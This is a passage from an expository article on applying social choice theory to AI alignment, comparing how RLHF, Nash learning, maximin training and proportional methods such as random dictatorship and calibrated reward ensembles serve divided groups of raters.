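A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that the method may achieve only half of what was possible. Gölz and colleagues proved that if each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

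$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}}$$

when there are many responses, however many raters take part. For large η this is about η/2.

Their proof extends the tie between x and y to more responses. With 100 responses, for example, 10% of raters get 1 from x and nothing from the others, as before, while 90% get 0.044 from each of the other 99 and nothing from x. Every pair of responses splits the raters evenly, so nothing in the data identifies x. Any method can only guess and will average about 0.04, whereas choosing x would give 0.10.

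Nash learning, which trains a policy that no other policy beats by majority, achieves exactly this limit. The reason is short. Write ū for average satisfaction and let ℓ be the increase in the chance of picking a response, from one half, when its advantage is 1, divided by η. For satisfaction between 0 and 1, Gölz and colleagues show that

$$P(x \succ y) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \eta\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\,\bar{u}(x) - \ell\,\bar{u}(y)\right)$$

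The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy. So if x is the Nash policy and y is the policy with the highest average satisfaction, the left side is at least zero. The average satisfaction of y is then at most that of x times 1/(4ℓ), the limit above.

RLHF has a weaker guarantee. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, it picks the Borda winner, and its distortion is between roughly η and a multiple of η².

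| η | Chance of picking a response that is better by 0.1 | Unavoidable distortion, which Nash learning achieves | Distortion that RLHF without a penalty cannot exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

RLHF can do much worse when it has to stay close to the starting model. One version of Gölz and colleagues' construction, with η = 10, has three responses and 10,000 raters.

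| | Popular response | Tolerable response | Niche response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,997 raters | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 raters | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the popular response appears in the comparisons 10,000 times as often as either of the others. The rewards of the other two then depend almost entirely on how they do against it. Both nearly always lose, but the niche response gets the higher reward because its three admirers make it lose slightly less often. Suppose also that the starting model almost never gives the popular response, and the limit on distance from that model prevents training from changing this. Training can then only shift probability between the other two responses, and it shifts nearly all of it to the niche one. Average satisfaction is over 300 times lower than if it had shifted to the tolerable one.

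In constructions like this, RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with η. If the developer doesn't draw the two responses in each comparison independently, the distortion can be unlimited even for a fixed η. Nash learning avoids this problem because its opponent must also stay near the starting model. The tolerable response then competes against the niche one and wins 73% of the time.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues showed that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the responses raters compare and those the starting model gives. In a representative case, the distortion of RLHF with a cap on rewards is roughly proportional to ηB, where B is the largest logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the starting model's output. When these frequencies match, RLHF with the cap does as well as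 Nash learning up to a constant factor. This makes the exponential result much less alarming, since in textbook RLHF raters compare responses from the starting model. The risk remains for developers who reuse comparisons of other models' responses, such as those in PRISM.

Gölz and colleagues point out that the website Chatbot Arena uses the same Bradley–Terry fit to rank language models from users' votes between two anonymous answers. Another model on the list could therefore be about η times as satisfying on average as the top one. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often, and under some uneven ways of choosing pairs, there is no limit to how much average satisfaction can be lost.

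None of these guarantees help when raters always choose what they prefer, which corresponds to an infinite η. In that older setting, the Borda count and every rule that always picks a Condorcet winner have infinite distortion. In the comic sketch, which is such a case, Nash learning always gives A, even if the 55 value B at 0.6 and would hardly mind getting it. Average satisfaction can also be high while the 45 get nothing.

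### Asking raters for more

Learning more from each rater helps with average satisfaction only if the developer is prepared to overrule majorities. Gölz and colleagues proved that even with several comparisons per rater, the unavoidable distortion stays the same for a large class of rules, including RLHF and Nash learning. Given m responses, these rules never put more than 1/m of the probability on a response that loses to all the others. In the example with 100 responses, a tiny change would make x lose to every other response, so these rules would choose it at most 1% of the time, even though it would still have by far the highest average satisfaction.

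For anyone who cares about inequality, one comparison per rater is not enough even under favorable assumptions. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, give each rater a linear reward, with a list of weights θ on features such as bluntness and humor. Every rater's list has the same length (the squares of the weights add up to 1), and the developer can ask about any trade-off between features. Under these assumptions, one comparison per rater does reveal the average:

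$$\bar{\theta} = \frac{1}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_q\left[\,Q(q)\, q\,\right]$$

Here q is a change in features drawn evenly from all directions, Q(q) is the share of raters who want that change, and c is a known constant. Adding up all the directions, each weighted by its support, gives the average rater's weights.

This is consistent with the earlier impossibility result because the assumption of equal lengths supplies the missing information. If everyone cares the same amount in total, someone who cares more about bluntness must care less about something else, and that affects which trade-offs they accept. But the assumption is hard to defend when one person depends on the assistant for a living and another opens it twice a year.

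Suppose half the raters want blunt answers, the other half want gentle ones just as strongly, and nobody cares about humor. In a second population, half want jokes, half hate them, and nobody cares about bluntness. Every possible comparison splits both populations 50–50. A developer who doesn't want to give answers that half the public dislikes should avoid bluntness in the first population and jokes in the second, but one comparison per rater can't show which population the raters belong to. Two comparisons per rater can reveal this, because if the raters who choose blunt feedback on an essay also choose it on a cover letter, the split is about bluntness.

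Ge and colleagues proved that two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the whole distribution of raters' weights, though estimating its finer details takes many more raters. One graded question per rater, such as whether the rater *strongly* prefers the first response, is also enough for almost any threshold of "strongly". This approach requires more control over how much the two responses differ, and the threshold must be the same for everyone. Halpern and colleagues report that Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis reached a similar conclusion for raters whose choices include Bradley–Terry noise, finding that one comparison per rater is too little and that richer answers can fix this.

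With the full distribution, a developer can maximize Nash welfare or penalize inequality directly. One measure that Ge and colleagues consider is average satisfaction minus α times the standard deviation, which reflects how widely satisfaction varies between people. In the sketch example, if the 55 value B at 0.1, this measure ranks A above B when α is below 0.9 and B above A when it is higher. But a heavy penalty can favor a response that everyone likes less. At α = 1.2, the refusal scores highest because it leaves everyone almost equally dissatisfied, even though all 100 raters prefer the gentler version. Nash and maximin welfare never rank a response above one that everyone likes better.

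Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that asking raters for the best of three responses, instead of the better of two, reveals essentially everything about their preferences under suitable assumptions. A three-way choice can show which responses appeal to the same people. If adding a third response to a choice between A and B takes votes from B but hardly any from A, the people who like the new response are mostly people who liked B. Response times also help, since people tend to decide faster when they feel strongly. But people also decide faster when the texts are short or when they are paid by the task, so a developer would have to correct for these effects.

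When raters must choose between two options, a split in their choices is also ambiguous. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines how a split can come from lasting differences between people, indifference that the forced choice hides, or both. A 50–50 split among people who don't care requires no compromise. Letting raters say that they have no preference would remove this ambiguity.

Much of this takes little extra work, because PRISM and Community Alignment already record who made each comparison. Anyone who trains on these datasets only has to keep that information.

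### Training for the worst-off group

The best-known attempt to put maximin welfare into practice is a method by Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*. With a reward model r for each group g, it looks for the policy

$$\max_\pi \; \min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r_g(y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

The method doesn't need demographic labels. It finds groups from the comparisons themselves, as long as the data show who made each one:

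1. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each.
2. Each rater joins the group whose reward model best explains that rater's choices.
3. Each reward model trains again on the comparisons of its own group.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the groups stop changing.
5. At each step of policy training, the program finds the group with the lowest average reward and trains the policy to raise it.

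In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A model trained on a single reward wrote positive but long reviews, while the maximin model wrote reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because neither group cared about the quality the other wanted, so one review could satisfy both. That wouldn't be possible if one group wanted blunt answers and the other wanted gentle ones.

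The larger test used a 7-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 simulated the raters. Chakraborty and colleagues first varied the sizes of two groups and measured how often a single reward model correctly predicted each group's choices.

| Size of the two groups | Accuracy for the larger group | Accuracy for the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
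| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

Most of the damage has occurred by the time one group is twice the size of the other, when the single reward model predicts the smaller group's choices no better than chance.

The team then trained policies for three pairs of groups and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the untrained model's. By the smaller group's standards, single-reward policies won 45% to 46% of comparisons when that group was outnumbered ten to one, while maximin policies won 56% to 60%. The team describes running the clustering on groups of equal size, so the fairer comparison is with single-reward policies trained on equal groups, which won 52% to 54%. The larger groups did no worse under maximin training than under that baseline. There were only 50 test prompts, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

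Later work pursues the same goal with different methods. Group Robust Preference Optimization (2024) applies that goal to training without a separate reward model, and SharedRep-RLHF (2026) shares learned information across the groups' reward models. MPO (2025), a method for mixing models already aligned to different preferences, connects maximin training with the simpler approach of maximizing a weighted sum of rewards. The maximin policy maximizes that sum under the least favorable weights.

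Those weights make the main objection to maximin training precise. Suppose 999 people in 1,000 value A at 1 and B at 0.1, while one person values B at 1 and A at 0. The maximin policy still gives B 53% of the time, the same share as when the second group had 45 members in 100. The least favorable weights put 47% of the total on that one person. Under Nash welfare, the policy gives B about once in 900 answers.

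A group that is hard to please has even more power. If one person gets 0.05 from their favorite response and nothing from any other, and everyone else gets at least 0.1 from that response, the maximin policy gives it every time, even if the others would be much happier with a different one.

A defender of maximin can reply that a small group sometimes should decide, for example when people in a mental-health crisis need a certain kind of answer and nobody else is much affected. That is a good argument for giving weight to need, but maximin gives the same power to any small group with unusual tastes. A developer can limit that power by ignoring groups below a certain size, or by maximizing the average satisfaction of the worst-off 10% of people, but both methods require someone to choose a cut-off.

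Someone also has to decide how to divide the raters into groups. A small set of raters may be part of a larger group if there are only two groups, but if there are ten, it may be the worst-off group and control the outcome.

Measuring which group is worst off is also unreliable. A reward model's scores have no fixed zero point, so a group can look better off than the others just because its scores are all shifted upward. The maximin policy would then neglect that group. A developer can set a common zero point by measuring each group's gain over the starting model. But this assumes all groups were equally well off to begin with, which is doubtful if the starting model already favored one of them.

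### Whose feedback to collect

Fairness between people also arises before any reward model exists, when a developer decides whom to ask. The AI models that supply many judgments today predict some people's preferences better than others'. In October 2026, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, proposed a way to spend a limited budget of human judgments. An AI model predicts each person's choices from a profile, and real answers replace some of the predictions. Let U be one minus the average squared error of the labels for a given person. The method chooses which answers to buy by maximizing

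$$\sum_i w_i\, \frac{(U_i + \varepsilon)^{\rho}}{\rho}$$

The developer can use the weights w to favor a chosen group, and ε is a small constant. Setting ρ = 1 gives the weighted average. The goal approaches Nash welfare as ρ approaches 0, and maximin as ρ becomes very negative. At the team's main setting of ρ = −5 and ε = 0.5, the same improvement counts about 1.8 times as much for a person whose labels score 0.77 as for one whose labels score 0.90.

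The program uses the predictions of three other AI models to estimate in advance which predictions are wrong. It then collects the answer with the largest expected gain, updates that person's score and repeats the process.

Ding and colleagues tested the method on simulated populations. They trained one policy entirely on AI predictions and another entirely on the true answers, and measured how well each predicted people's choices. With true answers for only 20% of comparisons, their method closed 75% to 86% of the gap between the two policies. The best competing method closed 50% to 59%, and collecting true answers where the AI was least certain closed 40% to 49%.

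With ρ = 1, doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the people raised the accuracy of their labels by 9 to 10 percentage points, but it used more than a third of the budget and lowered accuracy both on average and for the worst-served tenth. Lowering ρ to −5 recovered part of those losses but reduced the favored group's gain. Ding and colleagues also proved that once ρ is negative enough, the best allocation is the one that does most for the worst-served person, whatever weights the developer has set. The objection to maximin training applies here too, but to how the data budget is allocated rather than to the policy.

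The choice of priorities affected the trained policies much less than it affected the labels. In this experiment, finding the AI's mistakes mattered more than deciding whose mistakes to correct first. In the two collections where the team compared four settings of the weights and ρ, average accuracy, accuracy for the worst-served tenth and accuracy for the favored group each varied by at most 0.13 percentage points, while the method's advantage over random selection was at least 0.37 points.

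## Giving each group its share of the outcome

Maximin training can give one person in a thousand as much power as 45 people in a hundred. Proportional representation ties a group's influence to its size instead. In the comic-sketch example, a proportional system would give A, the full sketch, 55% of the time and B, the gentler version, 45% of the time, because those are the shares of raters who like each best. It would never give C, the refusal, because no rater likes it best.

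Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, turn this idea into a condition that anyone can check. They group people by their favourite response. Write $w_k$ for the share of people who rank response $y_k$ first, and $\pi(y_k)$ for how often the policy gives that response. A rule satisfies population-proportional representation if every profile has some α above zero for which

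$$\pi(y_k) \ge \alpha\, w_k \quad \text{for every response } y_k$$

If α is 1, each group gets exactly its share, because the probabilities and the shares both add up to 1. If α is 0.5, every group gets at least half its share. A policy's level of representation is the largest α it satisfies. A level of zero means that somebody's favourite response never appears.

### Shares for everyone or a certain win

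The condition asks for very little, since α can be tiny, but it still conflicts with Condorcet consistency, which requires the system to give a Condorcet winner every time. Suppose there are two responses, and a share s of people, more than half but not everyone, prefers A. Condorcet consistency then requires π(A) = 1 and π(B) = 0. Proportional representation requires

$$0 = \pi(B) \ge \alpha\,(1 - s)$$

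which is impossible, because α and 1 − s are both above zero. So no rule can satisfy both conditions. The same happens with more responses whenever the Condorcet winner isn't everyone's favourite.

The proof is short because the two ideals contradict each other. More data or better training cannot reconcile them, so a developer facing a 55–45 split must give up at least part of one. The conflict disappears when all raters share a favourite or when majority preferences form a cycle. In the example about leaving a job, 40% of raters liked x (the short answer) best, 35% liked y (the long one) and 25% liked z (a question about the user's circumstances). No response beat both of the others, so Condorcet consistency does not constrain the system, which can give the three responses in those proportions.

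Kim and colleagues also proved that RLHF and Nash learning both fail the proportionality condition if training has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the sketch example, Nash learning always gives A, so the 45 get nothing, while RLHF always gives B, so the 55 get nothing even though they are the larger group.

### Drawing one ballot from a hat

The simplest way to get exact proportions is to draw one person at random for each decision and follow that person's first choice. Theorists call this random dictatorship. It also works well when the list of responses changes. Adding a refusal that nobody ranks first has no effect, and adding extra wordings of B may split B's 45% among them but doesn't change A's 55%.

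Random dictatorship gives raters no reason to lie, because a rater's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then the rater gets whatever it ranks first. Few other rules have this property. In 1973 Allan Gibbard proved that when more than two responses can win, any method that picks a single winner without using chance either has a dictator or sometimes lets someone get a better result by misreporting what they want. Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the same for ranked ballots. Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem* notes that Gibbard's version also covers other kinds of ballot, so asking raters for grades instead of rankings doesn't avoid the problem.

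Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, extended the result to ranked ballots combined with a lottery. Any such method that nobody can manipulate is a random mixture of schemes in which either only one person's ballot counts or only two fixed responses can win. For example, a developer could draw two responses at random and hold a majority vote between them. A rater gains nothing by lying in that vote, but both responses may be bad. If the sketch request had a second, reworded refusal, one draw in six would pair the two refusals, although everyone prefers B to both.

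A corollary, which Gibbard credits to Hugo Sonnenschein, covers methods that never give a response when everyone prefers another. With at least three possible responses, the only such methods that nobody can manipulate pick a dictator at random. If everyone must count equally, each person must have the same chance of being picked.

Gibbard thought this result was bad news and called the surviving methods "grossly defective". Brandt takes a much more positive view in *Rolling the Dice* (2017), a survey of voting with chance, because an equal draw is fair and people already use similar draws to assign goods. Gibbard was writing about a community that must choose exactly one option. Brandt's view seems more apt for a system that answers similar requests millions of times, because the draws even out.

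Both theorists' results for random dictatorship assume that nobody is indifferent between options. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that once rankings can contain ties, no extension of the method keeps both its efficiency and even a much weaker form of its protection against manipulation. This matters for language models because raters often like two responses equally.

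Proportionality also satisfies fewer people on average. Brandt gives the example of three people, two of whom prefer a to b. Majority rule satisfies two thirds of them. Under a random draw, the two get their way with probability 2/3 and the third with probability 1/3, for an average of 5/9. In general, if a share s is on the larger side, the loss is

$$s - \left[s^2 + (1-s)^2\right] = (1-s)(2s-1)$$

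For the 55–45 split, average success falls from 55% to 50.5%. The loss is greatest for a 75–25 split, at 12.5 percentage points.

The loss can be much larger when some people care far more than others. Suppose 99 people slightly prefer x to y, while one person would lose a thousand times as much from x as each of them gains. Random dictatorship still gives x 99% of the time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proved that the worst-case loss has no limit. But the researchers found only a limited loss in four datasets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, unavoidable car crashes and language-model responses, because none had such a lopsided pattern. In the language-model data, some people still did worse than if the system had chosen at random.

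Wojtowicz and colleagues also showed that a developer doesn't need a separate model for each rater. They assume that each person's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features and that the system chooses between two options at a time. A single model can then give each person, on average over all requests, the same satisfaction as random dictatorship would, or come as close to it as the developer likes.

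Under the same assumptions, even RLHF behaves on average like a system that follows a randomly drawn rater on each request. This result, from Wojtowicz and colleagues, applies to a policy that picks each option as often as the reward model predicts raters would. Kim and colleagues find that RLHF has a representation level of zero because they consider a policy that always picks the option with the highest reward. In a two-way choice, proportionality therefore depends on how hard training pushes towards high scores. With three or more responses, the Borda ranking also distorts the shares.

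### What comparisons hide

A developer could find each group's share by asking every rater for a favourite and counting the answers. But standard training data consist of comparisons between two responses, and a developer cannot always work out the shares from these. Kim and colleagues prove this with two populations that have different shares but produce identical comparisons. Here the populations compare three toasts for a colleague's retirement, one funny, one warm and one formal.

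| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | ⅓ funny ≻ warm ≻ formal; ⅓ warm ≻ funny ≻ formal; ⅓ formal ≻ funny ≻ warm | ⅔ funny ≻ warm ≻ formal; ⅓ formal ≻ warm ≻ funny |
| Prefer funny to warm | ⅔ | ⅔ |
| Prefer funny to formal | ⅔ | ⅔ |
| Prefer warm to formal | ⅔ | ⅔ |
| Like funny, warm, formal best | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ⅔, 0, ⅓ |

Random dictatorship would give the warm toast a third of the time in one population and never in the other. No method that uses only the comparison percentages can produce both results, however many comparisons it has. Asking raters to pick the best of the three would solve the problem. So would having each rater compare all three pairs and recording who gave which answers, because those answers show each rater's whole ranking.

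### Capping each response's share

Kim and colleagues' method makes do with the percentages. Everyone who likes a response best also prefers it to each of the others, so the share of first choices can't exceed the response's worst result in any comparison. This gives each response a cap:

$$w_k \;\le\; u_k = \min_{y \ne y_k} P(y_k \succ y)$$

The policy then gives each response in proportion to its cap:

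$$\pi(y_k) = \frac{u_k}{\sum_j u_j}$$

| Response | Results against the other two | Cap | Policy gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, full sketch | 55% and 55% | 0.55 | 55% |
| B, gentler version | 45% and 100% | 0.45 | 45% |
| C, refusal | 45% and 0% | 0 | 0% |
| x, short answer | 65% and 40% | 0.40 | 40% |
| y, long answer | 35% and 75% | 0.35 | 35% |
| z, question first | 60% and 25% | 0.25 | 25% |

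The method recovers the true shares in both examples. It must do so whenever the caps add up to 1, because the shares also add up to 1 and none can exceed its cap.

In the toast example the caps are ⅔, ⅓ and ⅓, which add up to 4/3. The policy gives the funny toast half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. In both populations, the worst-served group gets three quarters of its share, and no policy could guarantee more without knowing which population it serves. In general, every group gets at least

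$$\frac{1}{\sum_j u_j}$$

of its share. A developer can calculate this figure from the comparisons, without knowing the true shares.

When the caps add up to more than 1, the policy can favor the wrong response. In another of Kim and colleagues' examples, 30% of people like response p best, only 10% like q best, and 60% prefer p to q. But q's lowest share in any pairwise comparison is 40% and p's is 30%, so the policy gives q 31% of the time and p only 23%.

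Near-copies are a more serious problem for language models. Suppose the pool contains ten wordings of the gentler sketch, and raters split evenly between any two of them. Each wording gets 45% against A, so each has a cap of 0.45. The caps add up to 5.05, so the policy produces A only 11% of the time, although 55% of raters like it best. Random dictatorship would still produce A 55% of the time. A developer would have to merge such copies before calculating the caps.

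### From proportions to majorities

Kim and colleagues add a parameter that moves the policy gradually from proportional shares towards the majority's choice. They call it β, but it has nothing to do with the β of RLHF, so it appears here as κ:

$$\pi(y_k) = \frac{u_k\, e^{\kappa u_k}}{\sum_j u_j\, e^{\kappa u_j}}$$

The table shows its effect on the comic sketch.

| κ | Policy gives A | Policy gives B | Part of their share that the 45 get |
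|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 45% | 100% |
| 10 | 77% | 23% | 51% |
| 20 | 90% | 10% | 22% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 1% |

As κ grows without limit, the policy settles on the response with the highest cap. If there is a Condorcet winner, it has the highest cap, because it gets more than half the votes against every other response, and each of them gets less than half against it. In the job example, which has no Condorcet winner, the policy would settle on x.

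The parameter κ doesn't resolve the conflict between the two ideals. At κ = 10, the majority no longer gets its choice every time, and the 45 get only half their share. That may be a sensible compromise, but a developer would have to justify the value of κ, since neither ideal determines it.

With κ at zero, the method also limits what a group can gain by lying. A group can't raise the cap of its own favourite by lying, since honest members already rank it first. It can only lower the caps of other responses, and those can't fall below the shares of the people who really like them best. The group's favourite therefore gets at most

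$$\frac{u_k}{u_k + 1 - w_k} \;\le\; \frac{1 + w_k}{2}$$

In the sketch example, this limit is 45% for the group of 45 and 55% for the group of 55, so neither group can gain anything. In the first toast population, the people who like the warm toast best can gain by pretending to like the funny one least. All three caps then become ⅓, and the warm toast rises from 25% to 33%, which is exactly their fair share.

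The guarantee is weaker in other cases. A group with 45% of the population could in principle push its favourite's share of the outcome up to 72.5%. Under RLHF, a group of that size can raise its favourite's share from zero to 100% by lying about its preferences.

### Tests on films and language models

Kim and colleagues tried the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. In each of 50 runs, they drew 100,000 comparisons, trained a policy to recommend a film and measured how often people preferred its recommendation to a random film.

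| Method | Win rate against a random film | Level of representation |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 0.778 | 0 |
| Nash learning | 0.777 | 0 |
| Caps, κ = 0 | 0.599 | 0.487 |
| Caps, very large κ | 0.778 | 0 |

The proportional version gave every group at least about half its share, but its win rate was much closer to the 0.5 expected from a random recommendation. The comparison favors RLHF because a film's win rate against a random film is its Borda score, and RLHF picks the film with the highest score. The caps averaged 0.189, so they added up to about 3.8 and guaranteed a representation level of only 0.26, but the policy achieved a considerably higher level.

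The team also let one group at a time lie to get its favourite film recommended more often. The average gain was 5.5 percentage points under RLHF, 1.7 under Nash learning and 0.09 under the new method at κ = 1.

A language model has too many possible responses to calculate every cap, so the team trained a model to find, for any response, the rival that does best against it. They then trained the policy towards the resulting caps. They used a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, and had a larger one, Llama 3.1 8B, simulate two groups of raters with opposite tastes. The baseline was DPO, which skips the separate reward model. Each cell shows the win rate against the starting model, followed by the level of representation.

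| What the groups disagreed about | Caps, κ = 0 | Caps, κ = 100 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple or expert language | 0.76, 0.54 | 0.77, 0.52 | 0.77, 0.52 |
| Concise or informative answers | 0.83, 0.14 | 0.87, 0.13 | 0.82, 0.14 |
| Friendly or unfriendly style | 0.84, 0.75 | 0.87, 0.70 | 0.83, 0.80 |

The differences in representation are small, and DPO did best on style. On the choice between concise and informative answers, every method left one group with about a seventh of its share. Kim and colleagues call the results encouraging initial evidence that their method scales. The results show that the method can run on a language model, but not that it makes the model noticeably more proportional. The representation figures are also uncertain, because the team had to estimate them from Llama's classification of the answers.

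### Several reward models instead of one

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep several reward models and give each a weight. They call such an ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for every two responses, the reward models that prefer one of them have the same total weight as the share of raters who prefer it. With weights $v_j$ that add up to 1, this means

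$$\sum_j v_j\, \mathbf{1}\left[r_j(y) > r_j(y')\right] = P(y \succ y')$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. For the comic sketch, two reward models are enough. One ranks A ≻ B ≻ C and has a weight of 0.55, and the other ranks B ≻ C ≻ A and has a weight of 0.45. Together they match all three contests exactly, which no single set of Bradley–Terry scores could do.

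The developer then trains one policy on each reward model. If the system picks a policy at random for each request, in proportion to the weights, it gives A 55% of the time and B 45%. The method doesn't require information about who the raters are or which group they belong to. It does require the split of votes on each pair, so it can't use data that record only the majority's verdict.

An ensemble can match a population's choices between every pair of options without matching the share of people who like each option best. For example, the rankings of the second toast population, with weights of ⅔ and ⅓, are also a perfectly calibrated ensemble for the first. Policies trained on those rankings would never give the warm toast, which a third of the first population likes best. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and point out that overcoming it would require richer data, such as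 choices from longer lists.

The ensemble can be small even if the population is huge. If a share p of people prefers one response to another, and someone draws k people at random, the expected squared error of their split is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k} \le \frac{1}{4k}$$

So some set of 25 reward models has an average squared error of at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove a guarantee of this form. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble, so they build theirs one model at a time. The first reward model learns the vote shares, each later one learns to correct the remaining error, and the program resets the weights after every addition.

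They tested this on four datasets with several judgments per pair. Human raters made the judgments in three of the datasets, and AI models made them in the fourth. Ensembles of two to four reward models matched the vote shares on new prompts better than the best possible single reward model that always sides with the majority. The improvement levelled off at around six models.

On divided questions, that benchmark is easy to beat, because a model that always sides with the majority in effect predicts a 100–0 split. In the most divided dataset, the average majority was 63%, so even two reward models that always contradicted each other, and thus always predicted 50–50, would have beaten the benchmark. The dataset of Reddit summaries was a harder test, with an average majority of 84%. The reward models in each ensemble also ranked sample responses differently. However, the team did not train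 a separate policy on each reward model, so they did not measure how varied the final answers would be.

### Second choices and lost compromises

Shares based on first choices ignore everything else in people's rankings. Suppose again that the 55 value B, the gentler sketch, at either 0.6 or 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first case, the proportional mix produces an average satisfaction of 0.65, compared with 0.78 from always giving B. In the second, it produces 0.53, compared with 0.55 from always giving A. The proportional mix lowers average satisfaction much more in the first case, even though people's first choices are the same in both.

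First choices also become less meaningful as the number of possible responses grows. With a thousand wordings of an answer to choose from, nearly every rater may have a different favourite. It makes more sense to assign shares to kinds of answer, such as blunt and gentle, but then someone has to decide which answers belong to each kind.

Random dictatorship never chooses a compromise that nobody ranks first. For example, all 100 raters might value response D, the full sketch without its two harshest lines, at 0.8. If B is worth 0.1 to the 55, they get an average of about 0.60 from the draw and the 45 get 0.45, so everyone would be better off with D every time. Kim and colleagues' method chooses D 31% of the time, but only because the comparisons can't rule out that D is somebody's favourite.

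Gibbard proved that some loss of this kind is unavoidable with a method where nobody can gain by lying. With at least three responses, the only such method that never leaves everyone preferring a different lottery lets a single fixed person decide everything. A developer who wants both shared power and good compromises must therefore accept some room for manipulation.

*Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2020) makes that trade with two methods. In one, the Nash lottery, people rate the options, and the method chooses the probabilities that maximize Nash welfare. If each group gets nothing from the other's favourite and there is no compromise, the two favourites win with probabilities of exactly 55% and 45%. If D is available and everyone values it at 0.55 or more, D always wins. But the calculation is hard for voters to follow,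 and giving one option a higher rating can also raise another option's chance of winning.

In their other method, MaxParC, people commit to a compromise if enough others do too. A rating of 40 for D means "I approve of D if fewer than 40% of people don't approve of it." The program works out who approves of which options and draws one ballot at random. It then picks the option with the most approvals overall from those that voter approves of.

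Nobody loses their share by offering to compromise. If all 100 raters give D a 40, they all approve it and D is certain to win. If the 45 give it a zero instead, 45% of people don't approve, so the condition fails for the 55 and their 55% chance goes back to A.

Heitzig and Simmons compared voting methods in over 2.5 million simulated decisions, with some voters honest and others strategic. They scored each voter's satisfaction from 0% for their least preferred option to 100% for their favourite.

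| Method | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Four common majoritarian methods | about 67% |
| A simple Condorcet method, the Nash lottery and MaxParC | about 61% |
| Random dictatorship | about 57% |

MaxParC recovered some of what random dictatorship loses, and its results were only about 60% as random by a standard measure. Most simulated voters still preferred the results of the majoritarian methods, which is unsurprising because majorities do well under them. To use either method, a developer would have to collect ratings and make sure the rated responses include a good compromise.

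### Answers by chance

A proportional policy can give two people different answers to the same question for reasons unrelated to either of them. A member of the 45 still has a 55% chance of getting the sketch they like least. Brandt notes that a proportional draw can pick an option that most people like less than another, and that this majority may resist it.

How much this matters depends on the stakes and on how often the draw happens. Brandt thinks a lottery would be controversial for electing a political leader but natural for choosing a restaurant or background music. Similarly, Heitzig and Simmons argue that hardly any newlyweds would toss a coin to decide which of them should run the household for good, but that tossing one for each of many small decisions is more reasonable because the wins even out.

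Most requests to an AI system are more like the small decisions. If one of the 45 people makes ten such requests, they have a 0.25% chance of never getting a gentle answer, whereas under majority rule they would never get one. A developer could also share out the answers over time instead of choosing them at random.

If the system can find out what a user wants, a lottery is wasteful. Halpern and colleagues suggest that the system could instead choose the policy in their ensemble that fits the user's stated preference. The case for a lottery is strongest when the system knows nothing about the user and the choice is a matter of taste.

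### Harmful views

Suppose 2% of raters want a system to explain how to make a poison. A strictly proportional policy would do so for one request in 50. Anyone who asked 50 times would have a 64% chance of getting the instructions, so even a small share of raters can make them easy for a persistent user to get. False statements that some raters believe raise a similar problem.

Raising κ shrinks small groups' shares much faster than large groups'. At κ = 5, the 45 in the sketch example would still get their favourite a third of the time, while the 2% would get theirs about once in 6,000 answers. But the formula treats harmless minority tastes the same way, and poison instructions are wrong for reasons other than how few people want them.

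Halpern and colleagues propose a different safeguard, which removes reward models that disagree with the population unusually often. For any b of at least 2, the reward models in a perfectly calibrated ensemble that disagree with a random rater more than b times as often as the best possible model have a total weight of at most 1/(b − 1). For example, if the best possible model disagrees with raters 5% of the time, the models that disagree more than 30% of the time have at most a fifth of the total weight, and removing them adds an average squared error of at most 0.04.

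This test works only where people mostly agree. If raters split 55–45 on everything, even the best model disagrees with them 45% of the time, and no model can disagree often enough to count as an outlier. A reward model could also pass the test if it is conventional on nearly every subject but dangerous on one.

Halpern and colleagues don't think a system should always mirror the public. They say a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested or sensitive subjects, but warn that an answer can look neutral and still have a biased framing. It is more reliable to remove dangerous and false responses before calculating shares, then apply proportionality to the rest. Counting first choices can't show which responses to remove, so someone has to judge them by their content.

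## Sharing out many decisions and offering several answers

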